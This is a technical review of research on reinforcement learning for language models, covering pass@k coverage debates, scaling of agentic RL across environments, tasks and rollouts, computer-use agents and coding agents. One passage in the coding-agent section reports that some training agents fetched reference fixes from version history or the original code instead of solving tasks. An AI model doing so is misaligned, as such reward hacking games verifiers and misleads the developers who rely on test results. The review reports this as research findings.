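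Training can also make a model unable to solve some problems in the subject it is trained on. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions by giving both many attempts at each problem, up to 1,024 on some tests. It covered mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families.

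The trained models did better than the base models with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

To see how the gap develops, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection at olympiad level. They then tested it on those problems and on 821 held-out ones:

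| Training steps | Held-out, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@256 | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The error rate for single attempts on held-out problems fell from 89.8% to 71.7%. Over the same period, the share of problems the model failed to solve in any of 256 attempts rose from 30.9% to 36.1%. The share of problems solved at least once fell even on the training problems, so poor generalization cannot be the whole explanation.

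Lucky guesses might inflate the base models' results, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. To check this, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, the base model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of its 25 hardest solved problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. They found the same reversal in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

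Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at selecting solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though that check covered only two problems. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when training used 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight, or when its answers were sampled more randomly after training. The researchers got similar results with all six RL algorithms they tried, and left open whether much longer training would change the outcome.

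### Longer training and wider coverage

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found that prolonged RL expanded the range of problems a model could solve. The Berkeley researchers cite it as the main evidence against Yue and colleagues, but say both studies are consistent with their own results because large gains in coverage tend to occur where the base model's coverage is low.

Training time alone does not explain the disagreement, because coverage kept falling as training continued in Yue and colleagues' run. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found the same decline when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH collection. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

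In their explanation, a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts probably has a success rate near 1/8. At that rate, the chance that all 256 attempts fail is (7/8)^256, or about one in a thousand trillion. Further practice on the problem cannot noticeably raise its pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts made up 16.0% of the training weight at the start and 64.3% by the end.

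Chen and colleagues therefore dispute what the fall in coverage means. They followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that a fair number became solvable early in training. Total coverage still fell because a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. Coverage can fall even when a model gains new abilities, so the fall is not enough to show, as Yue and colleagues infer, that there were none.

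In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests. Ordinary GRPO cannot learn from such problems because it subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves no signal when every rollout fails. Chen and colleagues give each wrong attempt a reward of −1, so as long as the algorithm does not subtract the average, training still makes the model less likely to repeat those attempts.

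### Both results in one study

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found coverage moving in both directions after the same training. The researchers drew 1,024 attempts at every problem from each model:

| Test | Model | Pass@1 before → after | Pass@1024 before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
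| BoxNet | Qwen | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| MATH500 | Gemma | 81.3% → 82.7% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Gemma | 24.4% → 27.8% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| BoxNet | Gemma | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

Five of the six mathematics results follow Yue and colleagues' pattern of higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024. BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets, shows wider coverage of the kind that *ProRL* reported. The base models rarely solved it, so they had more room to improve.

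The AIME figures are weak evidence for either side. Each exam has only 30 problems, and Qwen's coverage changed by two problems on each. On the 2024 exam, it lost one problem that the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and another that the base model had solved once. A statistical test gives p = 0.5 for each exam, so chance could easily explain both changes. The BoxNet result is stronger evidence, with a net gain of 17 problems out of 100 for Qwen.

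Gemma's result on BoxNet reverses the usual pattern. The model lost 2,819 correct attempts on the 16 problems it could already solve and gained 1,011 on 14 new ones, so its single-attempt error rate rose even though it could now solve nearly twice as many problems.

Sixteen attempts are too few to reveal the loss of rare solutions. On AIME 2024, Qwen's pass@16 rose from 51.4% to 67.2% while its pass@1024 fell. Meta takes the growth in Muse Spark's pass@16 as a sign that RL made the model more reliable "without compromising reasoning diversity", but the model could still have lost rare solutions. Meta also measured pass@16 on training data.

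### Reweighting strategies

The Berkeley researchers explain both gains and losses in coverage by proposing that a model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. In their account, RL makes strategies that succeed in training more likely, and because problems share strategies, this also affects problems outside the training set. Coverage improves on problems where the favoured strategies work and falls on problems that need a strategy that has become rarer.

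In an invented example, strategy A solves 70% of the problems and strategy B solves the other 30%. The base model uses each strategy half the time, so its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If training raises A's share to 90%, pass@1 rises to 66%, but the model now solves each of B's problems in only 10% of attempts, and pass@8 falls to 87%. The model can still use B, but if B's share shrank to 0.1%, the model would have only a 23% chance of solving one of B's problems in 256 attempts.

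Reweighting can also widen coverage. With 1,024 attempts, coverage depends mostly on problems with success rates near 1 in 1,000. If training raises the success rate on one such problem from 0.01% to 1%, its pass@1024 rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. The problem then appears newly solvable, although the model could already produce the solution. Wider coverage alone therefore doesn't show that RL taught the model a new strategy.

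To look for the mechanism, the Berkeley researchers compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after mathematics training, with 16 solutions per question from each version. A language model grouped the solutions by main method, which the researchers call a route, without seeing which version had written them. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and the drop was largest in programming. For one LiveCodeBench problem, the base model used three routes: a binary search, nested loops and a sorted list of positions. After training, all 16 solutions used the binary search.

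However, 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a route that did not appear among the base model's 16 solutions to the same question. These routes may not be new, because a route that the base model uses 2% of the time will be missing from 16 samples 72% of the time. Settling this would require knowing how many routes in a second batch of base-model solutions were also missing from the first.

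*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a similar idea as a theorem. If every strategy is the only way to solve some problems, then any training that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem, because making one strategy more likely makes others less likely. If, in addition, only strategies with below-average success solve the hardest problems, the base model always outperforms the trained one once the number of attempts is large enough.

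Liu's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions, though Liu presents it as settling the debate. Liu assumes a fixed set of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem. This rules out the possibilities in dispute, that training can discover new strategies or improve how the model carries out existing ones. Liu also shows that if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can favour it without any loss of performance. In the BoxNet results, Qwen improved at every number of attempts from one to 1,024, which shows that the base model does not always outperform the trained one at a practical number of attempts.

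*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still describes the debate as unresolved. It suggests that RL mainly improves how a model selects answers to problems that the base model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour at the edge of its ability. This account fits BoxNet better than either universal claim does, but a developer cannot use it to calculate the effect in advance. The choice of training problems can also reverse the effect. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, mathematics training raised Qwen's pass@1024 from 63.1% to 63.7%, while adding code lowered it to 60.5%.

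Some of the CodeContests losses were far too large to be sampling noise. In one problem, the program must compute the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts by sorting the list first. After training on mathematics and code, Qwen failed all 1,024 attempts because every program ran out of time, even though its pass@1 across the whole test rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

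More of the same training may not recover a problem like this, because GRPO needs an occasional success to reinforce. Methods that bring in solutions from outside have a better chance. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise argues that such training, or a search for solutions beyond the model's usual samples, can expand coverage because it changes which solutions the model can learn from.

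## Agents: how much more tasks, more environments and more attempts each reduce failure

The forecasts for mathematics and code mostly treat training as a single quantity, such as the amount of computing. A developer training an agent can spend the same budget on more kinds of software for the agent to work in, more tasks in the software it already has, or more attempts at each task. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate curve to each.

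### Three curves

In this study, an environment is the software the agent acts in, including its tools, the effects of using them and the program that checks the result. A task is a distinct instruction. Rollouts are attempts, counted for each combination of task and environment.

In the mathematics and code experiments, the agent solved mathematics problems using a Python server, and each new environment was a new version of that server. One version kept variables between calls and another didn't, while others blocked a common library or cut off output after 200 characters. In software engineering, a new bug report for the same repository counted as a new task, and a different test runner or way of editing files counted as a new environment.

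He and colleagues measured failure as L = −log(success rate), using the natural logarithm. L is 0.69 when half of the attempts succeed and 0.105 when 90% do, so at high success rates it is close to the error rate. For each quantity D, they fitted

L = K·D^(−α) + L∞.

L∞ is the error floor in this measure, and the rest is the reducible loss. K sets the size of the reducible loss, and each doubling of D multiplies it by 2^(−α), so a larger exponent α makes it shrink faster.

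Each curve varies the number of tasks, environments or rollouts over a 32-fold range and holds the other two fixed, with three runs at each setting. The runs that varied environments or tasks all used about two million rollouts and 1,000 updates. An agent trained in 256 environments therefore practised in each one only 1/32 as much as an agent trained in eight, so additional training cannot explain the benefit of more environments. In the runs that varied rollouts, more rollouts also meant more training.

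These are the exponents for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The last two columns use the exponents for mathematics and code.

| Quantity | α, mathematics and code | α, software engineering | Reducible loss removed by doubling | Increase needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 0.39 | 24.7% | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 0.24 | 16.5% | 14 times |
| Rollouts | 0.11 | 0.10 | 7.3% | about 550 times |

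When He and colleagues gave every run the same computing, the exponent for rollouts fell to 0.07, while the other two barely changed.

Suppose an agent has a loss of 0.7, of which 0.3 is irreducible. Its success rate is e^(−0.7), or 49.7%. Doubling the environments would cut the reducible 0.4 to 0.301 and raise the success rate to 54.8%. Doubling the tasks would raise it to 53.0%, and doubling the rollouts to 51.1%. Increasing any one of the three could not raise the success rate above e^(−0.3), or 74.1%.

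The three quantities also interact. When the agent had few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement, so progress is likely to stall early for a developer who writes thousands of tasks for a handful of environments. In another comparison, two runs with the same number of tokens and the same amount of computing ended 14 percentage points apart. They divided their data differently, but they also differed in how often the agent received a reward within an attempt, so the gap is not due to environments alone.

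### New software matters more than new interfaces

A developer can create a new environment by adding another repository, app or website, or by changing the tools and rules around an existing one. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* calls the first kind a new world and the second a new structure. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) similarly separates changes to an environment's interface from changes to its rules.

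To compare the two kinds, He and colleagues kept the number of environments at 64 and the computing fixed, then replaced variants of the same software with different software:

| Composition of the 64 environments | Software engineering | Apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 world, 64 variants | 18.0% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 worlds, 32 variants each | 22.4% | 32.8% | 28.5% |
| 4 worlds, 16 variants each | 25.2% | 35.6% | 31.3% |
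| 8 worlds, 8 variants each | 26.1% | 36.5% | not tested |

Success rose at every step, though by less each time. The first two columns show results on repositories and apps absent from training. The website results are weaker evidence because the test tasks used the same five sites as the training pool, so adding a site to training also made the test more familiar to the agent.

A joint fit gave an exponent of 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structures. The exponents for tasks range from 0.24 to 0.27, too close to the one for structures to tell apart, so the advantage of environments over tasks comes mainly from new software. Mathematics and code is an exception. All its environments are variants of one Python server, so its exponent of 0.41 comes from structure alone. Changing only the content, such as the random seed that generates a problem, gave an exponent of 0.07.

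Prices can change the ranking. He and colleagues estimate that generating a structural variant costs $4.10 and a task $0.18, so tasks are the better purchase where the two have about equal exponents. New worlds give the largest return per dollar as long as each costs less than roughly $40. The researchers acknowledge that a repository with working tests plausibly costs more than that.

### What denser rewards changed

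Most of the experiments gave one reward at the end of an attempt. He and colleagues also tried denser rewards, in which a second model scored the attempt at several points along the way. This had the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by 1.4 to 2.1 and left the exponents for environments and tasks unchanged.

That gain is small because the exponent for rollouts is only 0.11, so the multiplier removes just 4% to 8% of the reducible loss. A separate fit in the appendix gives an exponent of 0.18 for the number of scores per attempt, which would mean that adding three intermediate scores removes about 22% of that loss. The paper does not reconcile the two estimates, but it reports that doubling the intermediate scores made up for halving the rollouts, to within half a percentage point in success rate.

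### Where synthetic data began to do harm

Real environments and tasks are scarce, so developers use language models to generate synthetic ones. He et al. mixed real and synthetic data in different proportions and estimated how much real data each synthetic item was worth. They also looked for the point where success fell 5% below the level reached with real data alone.

| Synthetic data | Worth of one item, in an equal mix | Synthetic items per real one at peak success | Synthetic items per real one at the 5% drop |
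|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.71 real items | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| Tasks | 0.54 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Rollouts | 0.34 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The researchers attribute the order to how much each kind of data is checked against something outside the model. An environment is a program, so running it exposes many mistakes. A synthetic task only needs a result that a verifier can check. Synthetic rollouts come from the model's own habits, and training on them reinforces those habits.

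The order of these limits is more certain than their exact values. By another measure in the same paper, success with synthetic tasks drops below the real-data level at a ratio of 4.0, which contradicts the finding that it is already 5% below at 3.4. All these experiments used mathematics and code, so the figure of 9.4 applies to variants of a Python server, and generated copies of a complex business application could reduce success at a lower ratio. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) argues that synthetic data can contain artifacts that limit how well an agent's skills transfer, and favours tasks based on realistic professional work.

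### A forecast for a larger budget

He et al. used the curves to work out how to divide a budget between environments, tasks, rollouts and model size. They fitted this plan to models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, then tested it on a 14-billion-parameter model with four times the largest budget used in the fit. They predicted a success rate of 51.7% and measured an average of 51.3% over three runs.

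| Division of the budget | Measured success |
|---|---|
| Fitted plan | 51.3% |
| Data budget split equally among the three kinds | 47.3% |
| Nearly everything spent on rollouts | 42.9% |

This is a real extrapolation, but it tests only one point. The equation used to predict the success rate has no term for model size, although the test changed both the model and the budget. The plan also called for 500 environments, but the generator could produce only 384 distinct ones, so the researchers reused existing interfaces with other software to make up the difference.

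The rollout-heavy plan also kept the model at a fixed, small size, so some of the 8.4-point gap may come from model size. At small budgets, all three plans performed within about a point of each other.

### How far to trust the exponents

He and colleagues claim only the order of the exponents, with environments first, then tasks, then rollouts. They found this order in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject they tested, including models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The exponents differed by up to 0.05 between families. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and the results come from a single preprint.

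Their caution about the values is justified, because one of their own tables conflicts with the curve for environments. Before the main experiments, they looked for settings at which doubling any one quantity would hardly matter. There, going from 256 to 512 environments raised success from 31.2% to 31.5%, but an exponent of 0.41 and the paper's L∞ of about 0.10 predict a rise to about 41%. The exponent might apply only to the part of the loss that comes from having too few environments, as in the paper's combined equation. Even then, the published constants imply a gain of more than two points. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and until someone does, developers should not use 0.41 to estimate how much adding environments would reduce failure.

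The value of L∞ is also a long extrapolation. A loss of 0.10 corresponds to 90% success, far above the 31% in that check.

### What other groups found when they added environments

Other groups have found mixed results from adding environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 in pools of 50, 75 and 85 environments, and larger pools consistently improved multi-turn tool use. But *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), which used reasoning problems, found almost no benefit from going from 50 environments to 300. Training on 50 raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 49.2 to 50.2, and training on 300 raised it to 50.4. Combining the same 300 environments into composite problems raised it to 51.9.

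In *CrossEnv* (2026), agents trained on tasks that spanned several environments also did better than agents trained in one environment at a time. They were better at reusing the output of one tool in a later step. But on one of the three tests, they only matched the base model. *EnvHarness* (2026) instead reshaped existing environments, which raised success on a shopping test from 66.0% to 67.4% but slightly lowered it on unfamiliar household tasks, from 89.6% to 88.8%.

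More environments can also make an agent worse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, trained models that read images in up to 200 environments, with total computing fixed. Performance rose and fell as they added more. For a 4-billion-parameter model, they compared the full pool with 30 environments chosen to cover a wide range of abilities without conflicting or repeating one another:

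| Training | Single-turn tasks in new environments | Multi-turn tasks in new environments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 environments | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 random environments | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 selected environments | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Training in all 200 environments lowered the multi-turn score below that of the untrained model. Zhu and colleagues found that updates from different environments sometimes pulled the model in opposite directions, especially when it had to read images. One model trained on a mixture of environments performed 10.7% worse than separate models trained for each environment when the tasks used images, but only 1.3% worse when text replaced the images. This may explain part of the disagreement with He and colleagues, whose mathematics and code experiments used text. Zhu and colleagues also note that a fixed budget may have left some environments undertrained.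 A 2025 survey, *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, had already warned of diminishing returns from merely adding more varied environments.

### Agents that operate a computer

In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to agents that use ordinary software, building 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, most of them imitations of web applications. Training on about 11,000 of these tasks raised a 397-billion-parameter model's success rate from 62.2% to 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday desktop work. On WebArena, whose websites were not in the training pool, the rate rose from 54.0% to 56.0%.

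Wang and colleagues also varied the number of tasks in RL runs on a smaller model. The run with 12,000 tasks scored higher than those with 3,000 and 1,400, and its score showed no sign of levelling off.

Wang and colleagues tested environment diversity only with imitation training, because RL would have cost too much. Going from 10 to 80 environments, with 3,000 demonstrations in both cases, helped modestly. Doubling the demonstrations to 6,000 helped considerably more. This doesn't directly contradict He and colleagues' ordering, since a demonstration from a stronger model is not an RL rollout and the additional demonstrations may have covered new tasks. But it also doesn't support Wang and colleagues' claim that more demonstrations cannot replace more environments. Testing that claim would require a run with 6,000 demonstrations in 10 environments, which they did not include.

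*Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, 2026) extended this work to about 40,000 tasks, with enough cloud computing to run tens of thousands of environments at once. The agent sees only screenshots and acts through the keyboard and mouse. It scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 73.3% for the general model Qwen3.7. On OSWorld 2.0, which consists of long workflows, it completed 18.5% of the tasks, up from 2.5%.

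RL accounts for only part of that improvement. In the final RL run, the partial-credit score on held-out tasks rose from 0.734 to 0.770 after 800 updates, then slipped to 0.762 by update 1,000. At the peak, the shortfall from a perfect score was 14% smaller than before RL. Between earlier rounds of training, the developers also changed the demonstrations, the models that produced them and the selection of tasks. They warn against reading the improvement from round to round as a scaling curve. Qwen-CUA therefore shows that the whole process works at this size, but not how much the additional environments contributed.

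Changing an agent's tools can also make familiar software harder for it to use. When the same agent's developers gave it a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard, it needed fewer turns on a test of personal computer tasks, but its score fell from 58.7 to 55.1. They attribute the drop to poor decisions about when to switch tools. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training on varied tasks, environments and harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools.

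## Coding agents trained on real repositories

A coding agent that repairs a real repository starts with a description of a problem and a copy of the project's code. It searches the files, edits some of them, runs commands and submits its changes. The verifier then runs tests. In the SWE-bench benchmark, tests that failed because of the problem must pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it meets both conditions and 0 otherwise. Researchers often report results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such problems, some of which have faulty tests.

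An agent's commands and edits are recorded, so researchers can check which mistakes became rarer during training as well as how often the agent failed. Few have published counts for each type of mistake, and most report only the overall success rate.

### RL alone on 6,000 tasks

In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, using RL without any further imitation training, so their result isolates the effect of RL. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 41.8% to 56.4%. Its error rate fell from 58.2% to 43.6%, a relative drop of 25%. If each problem counts once, failures fell from 291 to 218 out of 500. Two passes over 500 problems would seldom differ by more than about six percentage points by chance, so luck in testing cannot explain the 14.6-point gain.

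The training tasks came from SWE-smith, a collection of 59,136 tasks made by inserting bugs into 128 real Python repositories. The benchmark uses problems that people reported in real projects, so the skill carried over from artificial bugs to natural ones.

Much of the collection was unusable. He, Zhang and colleagues removed 18,033 tasks with no problem description and 1,265 whose code was missing, along with tasks that required more than 200 tests. The untrained model then attempted each remaining task four times. The researchers dropped the tasks it always solved, kept about 5,000 that it solved only sometimes, and added 1,000 that it never solved so that the set would not be too easy.

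The filter removes most of the tasks that would give GRPO no signal. In the unfiltered pool of *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a screening model failed all four attempts on 72.7% of the tasks and succeeded in all four on another 13.4%. The researchers then ran otherwise matched training on different sets of 951 tasks. Average success on validation tasks rose to 67.1% when they used tasks the screening model had solved one to three times out of four, but ended where it had started when they used a random sample from the unfiltered pool. More training on repositories is therefore not enough to lower the error rate, because the tasks also have to suit the model's current ability.

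During training, some of the Agent Lightning agents obtained the reference solution from the project's version history or by downloading the original code, instead of working out a fix. He, Zhang and colleagues hid the history and blocked network access except to approved services.

### Did the improvement level off?

He, Zhang and colleagues give two scores on SWE-bench Verified, one from before training and one from step 208. Two scores are too few to show whether the error rate was still falling or had begun to flatten. The researchers also did not fit a curve to an early part of the run and test it on the rest, as Khatri and colleagues did for mathematics. The two scores show that RL can remove many errors from a coding agent, but a developer could not use them to forecast the effect of another 200 steps.

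Du and colleagues tested more often. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, on 2,699 tasks for three passes (126 steps). During the run with the OpenHands harness, they evaluated the model 26 times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Its score rose from 64.0% at the start to a best of 70.4%, the headline result, and was 68.6% at the last evaluation. The highest of 26 noisy scores tends to overstate the improvement, so the final score is the safer estimate. The 1.8-point difference between the best and final scores is too small to show whether progress had stopped.

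Du and colleagues also found that the training tasks became less informative as the model improved. In the same run, the share of groups with eight successes or eight failures rose from 44.7% in the first pass to 51.4% in the last. Fewer groups failed completely, but more succeeded completely. The arithmetic of GRPO implies this slowdown for a fixed set of tasks, and a developer could delay it by adding harder tasks.

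A third model did level off. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained a model with 30 billion parameters. In one stage, the model received a bug report and some relevant files and wrote a fix directly, without working as an agent. Another language model judged the fixes, because most of the problems had no environment in which to run tests. This stage typically converged within 40 to 50 steps and lowered the error rate on SWE-bench Verified from 58.1% to 55.7%, a much smaller drop than in Agent Lightning. The comparison doesn't show why the drop was smaller, because the model, the starting point and the verifier all differed.

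### Which mistakes became rarer

Du and colleagues provide the most useful breakdown of failures. They classified every attempt in the first and last of the 26 evaluations by how far it got. Converted from percentages to counts, the results are:

| Outcome on the 500 problems | First evaluation | Last evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 319 | 343 |
| Edited the right file but did not fix the problem | 131 | 109 |
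| Edited the wrong file | 32 | 15 |
| Made no edit | 8 | 4 |
| Used up its budget while repeating itself | 8 | 27 |
| Environment or verifier failed | 2 | 2 |

Attempts that edited the wrong file fell by about half. Wrong fixes in the right file fell by only a sixth and remained the largest group, at 69% of all failures. So training helped the agent more with finding the faulty code than with repairing it correctly.

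Repetition more than tripled. Failures in the three shrinking categories fell by 43 in total, but attempts that ran out of budget rose by 19, cancelling 44% of the improvement. Some attempts that would once have ended in a wrong fix may now end in a loop, but the counts can't confirm this because they don't track individual problems.

If the two evaluations were independent samples, chance would rarely produce the changes in wrong files and repetition, but it could produce the fall in wrong fixes. All the counts come from one training run. The classification is more reliable for wrong files than for repetition, because a program can read from the record whether the agent edited the right file but has to infer from repeated actions that the agent was stuck.

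A repair that crashes, one that runs but leaves the bug in place, and one that breaks another feature can all fall into the same category, a wrong fix in the right file. The figures therefore cannot show whether RL made the agent less likely to damage working code.

### More checking and longer attempts

To see how the agent's habits changed, Du and colleagues compared 420 attempts from the beginning of the same run with 420 from the end:

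| Behaviour | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Reread a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Ran the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reproduced the problem before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Files examined before the first edit | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Solved the task despite a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% |

The agent examined twice as many files before its first edit, which fits the drop in edits to the wrong file. It also checked its work more often. But its success after a failed command hardly changed, so the training appears to have taught it more about preventing mistakes than about recovering from them. These changes occurred together, but Du and colleagues did not test whether the extra checking caused the extra successes.

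The attempts also became much longer, with the average rising from 47 turns to 83 and from about 43,500 tokens to 90,900. The reward depended only on the final tests, so extra steps carried no penalty unless they used up the model's budget. This may explain why more attempts ended in repetition. Each attempt also became roughly twice as expensive for a developer who pays per token, which the error rate does not reflect.

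The share of training tasks that the model solved in all eight attempts rose from 28.3% to 39.4%, while the share it solved at least once rose only from 83.2% to 87.9%. As in the mathematics experiments, the model mainly became more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time. However, these results come from tasks the model was trained on, and eight attempts are too few to show whether it stopped finding rare solutions.

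The average again included both gains and losses. Between the first pass and the last, the measured success rate rose on 1,136 tasks and fell on 445. Each rate comes from only eight attempts, so some of the declines must be sampling noise. Du and colleagues therefore do not treat the declines as evidence of forgetting.

In another of their runs, they trained an older model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 449 tasks, and its validation success fell from 23.0% to 1.4% in 29 steps. The length of a typical attempt fell from about 19 turns to one. The model wrote its commands as ordinary text instead of calling the tool that would run them, so they never ran. Almost every group of attempts then failed, which left GRPO with no successes to reinforce. This error had been uncommon but became nearly universal within a few steps, which a curve fitted to the earlier steps would not have predicted.

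### One reward for a long attempt

In the OpenHands run, a single pass-or-fail result eventually served as the training signal for about 91,000 tokens of work. When an attempt fails, GRPO discourages its sound turns along with the bad ones. Credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions deserve the reward, gets harder as tasks get longer, because a single mistake affects a smaller share of the attempt but still determines the result.

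Real agent software may summarize a long conversation to save space, or convert earlier text back into slightly different tokens. The attempt is then no longer one continuous sequence, so the trainer has to split it. In the Agent Lightning run, only 36% of attempts remained whole, and the average attempt produced 2.4 training samples. Each sample received the reward of the whole attempt.

Splitting an attempt into several samples affects the average reward that GRPO subtracts. Suppose one attempt succeeds, with a reward of 1, and is split into three samples, while another fails, with a reward of 0, and remains whole. The average over attempts is 0.5, giving advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. The average over samples is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4, or 0.75, giving +0.25 for each part of the success and −0.75 for the failure. The second calculation reinforces each part of the success half as strongly, even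 though the agent did the same work.

He, Zhang and colleagues argue for averaging over attempts rather than samples. With that change alone, their best validation score was 33.1%, compared with 35.0% when they averaged over samples. The loss still gave more weight to attempts with more tokens, and they had found that many long failures in one batch could make training unstable. When they also gave every attempt equal weight in the loss, the score rose to 38.2%. The validation set contained only about 400 tasks, so differences of two to five points are suggestive at best. Still, the way training averages and weights attempts may affect how far the error rate falls, even though these choices have no connection to programming.

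### Starting again from the middle

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses credit assignment by letting an agent resume a failed attempt. The system saves the files and the conversation after every turn. If two initial attempts at a task both fail, the model reviews them using test feedback, selects an earlier point and writes a different next action. The agent then continues from there without further help.

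Resuming from a partly completed attempt can help because the chance of success falls with each remaining step. Suppose a task takes 80 steps and each one is 98% reliable, independently of the others. An agent starting from scratch succeeds 20% of the time, while one that resumes after 60 correct steps succeeds 67% of the time. On tasks where complete attempts would nearly always fail, resuming gives GRPO successful attempts to train on.

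Resuming an attempt also narrows which steps receive credit. Each task has eight attempts: two from the beginning and three continuations of each. If at least one initial attempt succeeded, the continuations train the model only on the steps after they branched off. If both failed, a successful continuation receives an advantage of 1 and a failed one receives 0, so training reinforces the repair without penalizing failed attempts. The first successful continuation also receives credit for the earlier steps it reused.

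Liu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 2,115 repository tasks with long reference solutions and compared SPROUT with ordinary GRPO on the same tasks. The table gives error rates:

| Test | Problems | Before RL | After GRPO | After SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard (repository repairs) | 51 | 37.3% | 25.5% | 15.7% |
| DeepSWE (long engineering tasks) | 113 | 62.8% | 66.4% | 59.3% |
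| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 89 | 50.6% | 60.7% | 36.0% |

Ordinary GRPO lowered the error rate on one test and raised it on two. But the tests are small, and the increases amount to about four problems on DeepSWE and nine on Terminal-Bench, so chance could explain either. The difference between GRPO and SPROUT on Terminal-Bench, about 22 problems, is much less likely to be due to chance. SPROUT also reduced the time per training step from 3.8 hours to 2.3.

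SPROUT's advantage comes partly from resuming in the middle and partly from its reviewer, which sees which tests failed. Ordinary GRPO uses only the final pass or fail. In a separate experiment without training, Liu, Wang and colleagues applied the same search to GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE, and it found a solution to 85.8% of the problems. The figure was 53.1% when the reviewer saw only that an attempt had failed, and 49.6% when the agent resumed without a suggested action. These percentages rely on feedback from the benchmark's own tests, so they don't measure what the model would achieve unaided.

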